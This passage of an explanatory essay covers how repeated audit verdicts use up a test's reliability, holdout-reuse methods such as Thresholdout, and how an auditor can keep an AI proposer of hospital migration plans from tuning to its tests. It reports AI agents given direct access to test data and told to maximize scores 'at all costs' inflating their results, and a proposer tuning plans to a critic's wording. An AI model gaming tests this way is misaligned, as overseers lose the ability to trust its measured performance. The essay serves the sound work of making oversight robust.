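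A version that its developers chose after hearing *k* verdicts may suit those particular 1,000 cases. But *k* yes-or-no verdicts can form at most 2^*k* different sequences, and each sequence leads to one final version. So there are at most 2^*k* versions that could have come out, and anyone who knew the developers' method could have listed them all before the auditor drew its cases. The chance that the test misleads on at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2^*k* × 2*e*^(−2*nε*²). Setting this equal to *δ* gives

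*ε* = √((*k* ln 2 + ln(2/*δ*))/(2*n*)).

| Verdicts heard, *k* | Possible versions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 points |
| 20 | about 1 million | 9 points |
| 200 | about 10⁶⁰ | 27 points |

After 200 verdicts, a system that succeeds in 95% of the test cases might succeed in as few as 68% of cases in general. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the general form of this argument. It assumes that the verdicts are the proposer's only source of information about the tests, but nothing about the proposer's ability or goals.

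Numerical scores use up the test much faster than yes-or-no verdicts. A score out of 1,000 can take 1,001 values, so it can carry about as much information as 10 verdicts, and by this bound 20 such scores use up the test as much as 200 verdicts. Fresh cases restore the original margin. When the hospital compares restored records with live ones, it can draw 60 new patients each time with almost no effort, and then it doesn't matter how many earlier samples the coach has heard about.

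### An auditor that mostly stays silent

Dwork and colleagues offer a way to reuse old cases when new ones are expensive. The proposer can freely study one set of cases. It can access a second set, the holdout, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which answers questions such as "how often does this version succeed?"

For each question, Thresholdout computes the answer on both the open set and the holdout. If the two answers are close, it returns the one from the open set. The proposer could have calculated that answer itself, so it learns only that the holdout's answer is close to it. If the answers differ by more than a threshold, such as one percentage point, Thresholdout returns the holdout's answer with random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold so that the proposer can't work out its exact value. Each disagreement uses up one unit of a budget, and Thresholdout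 stops answering when the budget is gone.

The number of questions the first algorithm can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the budget for disagreements grows more slowly than the square of that size. A second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no, where yes means there is a problem, and limits the number of yes answers. Both work because an expected answer reveals very little about the holdout.

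The corresponding rule for plans would be to give the coach a generous set of practice tests and have the auditor report only when its own results are clearly worse than the practice results. A coach that improves plans honestly would trigger few reports and use little of the budget, while one that tunes plans to the practice tests would soon use it up. But the guarantee requires many independent cases, so it suits an AI system that writes thousands of plans better than a hospital with one.

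### Reuse has often done little harm

The bound describes the worst case. In machine learning, where researchers reuse the same tests for years, the actual damage has often been small. Models scored lower on new versions of the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes the overfitting from reuse as "limited to non-existent". *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a study of about a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle also found little sign of such overfitting.

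One explanation is that competing models make similar predictions, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer distinct attempts on the test. If so, this similarity would help protect a benchmark, even though it weakens a panel of judges. Another explanation is that the winning methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, which can't carry much information about the quirks of a particular test.

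In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested the second explanation with AI agents that develop machine-learning models. On eight data sets, an agent that was told only whether each attempt beat its previous best did as well as one that saw full scores. They then compressed the agents' successful methods into notes of at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, and gave each note to a new agent that had no access to the test. The new agent matched or came within 5% of the original result in 38 of 41 cases.

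The results changed when agents had direct access to the test data and were told to maximize the score "at all costs". In 38 of 102 cases, their score on the test data was then more than 10% better than on data they hadn't seen. Those gains disappeared when a new agent worked from a short note. Failure to reproduce the result flagged all 38 inflated cases and only 6 of the other 64.

A similar test might work for plans. The approver could summarize a revised plan in a sentence or two, have another proposer write it up, and see whether the critic still approves. A step like "Restore the backup on a spare machine before the switch" would survive the rewriting, but an approval that depended on the exact phrase "established continuity procedures" might not. The test wouldn't catch a fault in the idea itself, such as the simultaneous edits, because the summary would preserve it.

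Ordinary tuning is sometimes harmful. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found some overtuning in about 40% of runs when choosing training settings. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that researchers commonly tune settings directly on the test set, and that no earlier study had isolated the effect of this on a widely used benchmark.

Schools are a less reassuring example. Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, studied a district that had replaced its standardized test. Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the new test was introduced, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils whose teachers no longer prepared classes for it. These pupils scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when it was the official test.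 The teachers had evidently taught to each test in turn. They were under pressure to raise scores and knew the test format well, so their position is closer to that of a coach rewarded for approvals than to that of a researcher who wants a better image classifier.

### What a larger test cannot find

A larger *n* shrinks the margin of error around the success rate on tests of the same kind, but it doesn't make those tests measure anything new. A million more test cases would give an extremely precise estimate of the digit checker's acceptance rate but no information about the earlier digits.

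The auditor's 1,000 simulated hospitals have the same limitation. If the simulator never has two nurses edit one record at the same moment, no number of cases will show that the plan loses prescriptions when that happens. Simulators written by different teams would help if only one team had left this out, but the teams' errors are correlated, which makes it more likely that they all did. If an employer can pay for only one, an afternoon with a nurse who has lived through a migration is probably a better choice than 10,000 more cases.

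Auditors should therefore spend some of their effort looking for kinds of fault that nobody has listed yet, for example by studying migrations that failed elsewhere. This work is hard to reward because most searches find nothing, but repeating the existing tests can't replace it.

### Using what the auditor finds

This secrecy lets known faults recur. If the auditor discovers that plans keep losing prescriptions and tells only the approver, the approver can reject those plans, but the coach will keep producing them. The experiment with the digits showed how much a proposer can gain from audit findings, so an organization that never passes them on wastes some of its best information.

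The auditor can report some findings to the coach and withhold others as a test. Suppose it finds 40 kinds of fault and reports 30. If the other 10 also become less common in later plans, the coach has probably improved the way plans are made. If those 10 are as common as before, the coach may only have worked through the list. The auditor should still report anything dangerous, such as lost prescriptions at a hospital, even if that weakens the test.

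The auditor can also pass on general lessons instead of the details of its tests. "Find out how both systems handle simultaneous edits" helps with every future migration, while "the audit failed case 212 because of the pharmacy table" mostly helps with case 212. But even a general lesson carries information. Under Bertran and colleagues' worst-case bound, a 32-token note from a vocabulary of 100,000 could reveal as much information as about 550 yes-or-no verdicts. They consider this bound loose, since far fewer notes would make sense, but an auditor that writes explanations still can't count each one as a single verdict.

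The last remedy is to retire a test once the auditor has explained in detail why a plan failed it. The coach can then use the old test for practice, and the auditor needs a new one. If the auditor reveals only pass or fail, it makes sense to keep using the same test, because reuse gives a smaller margin. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 cases for five audits. If it divides them into five sets and uses each set once, every audit has a margin of about 10 percentage points. If it uses all 1,000 cases in every audit and reveals only pass or fail, the margin is still below 6 points at the fifth.
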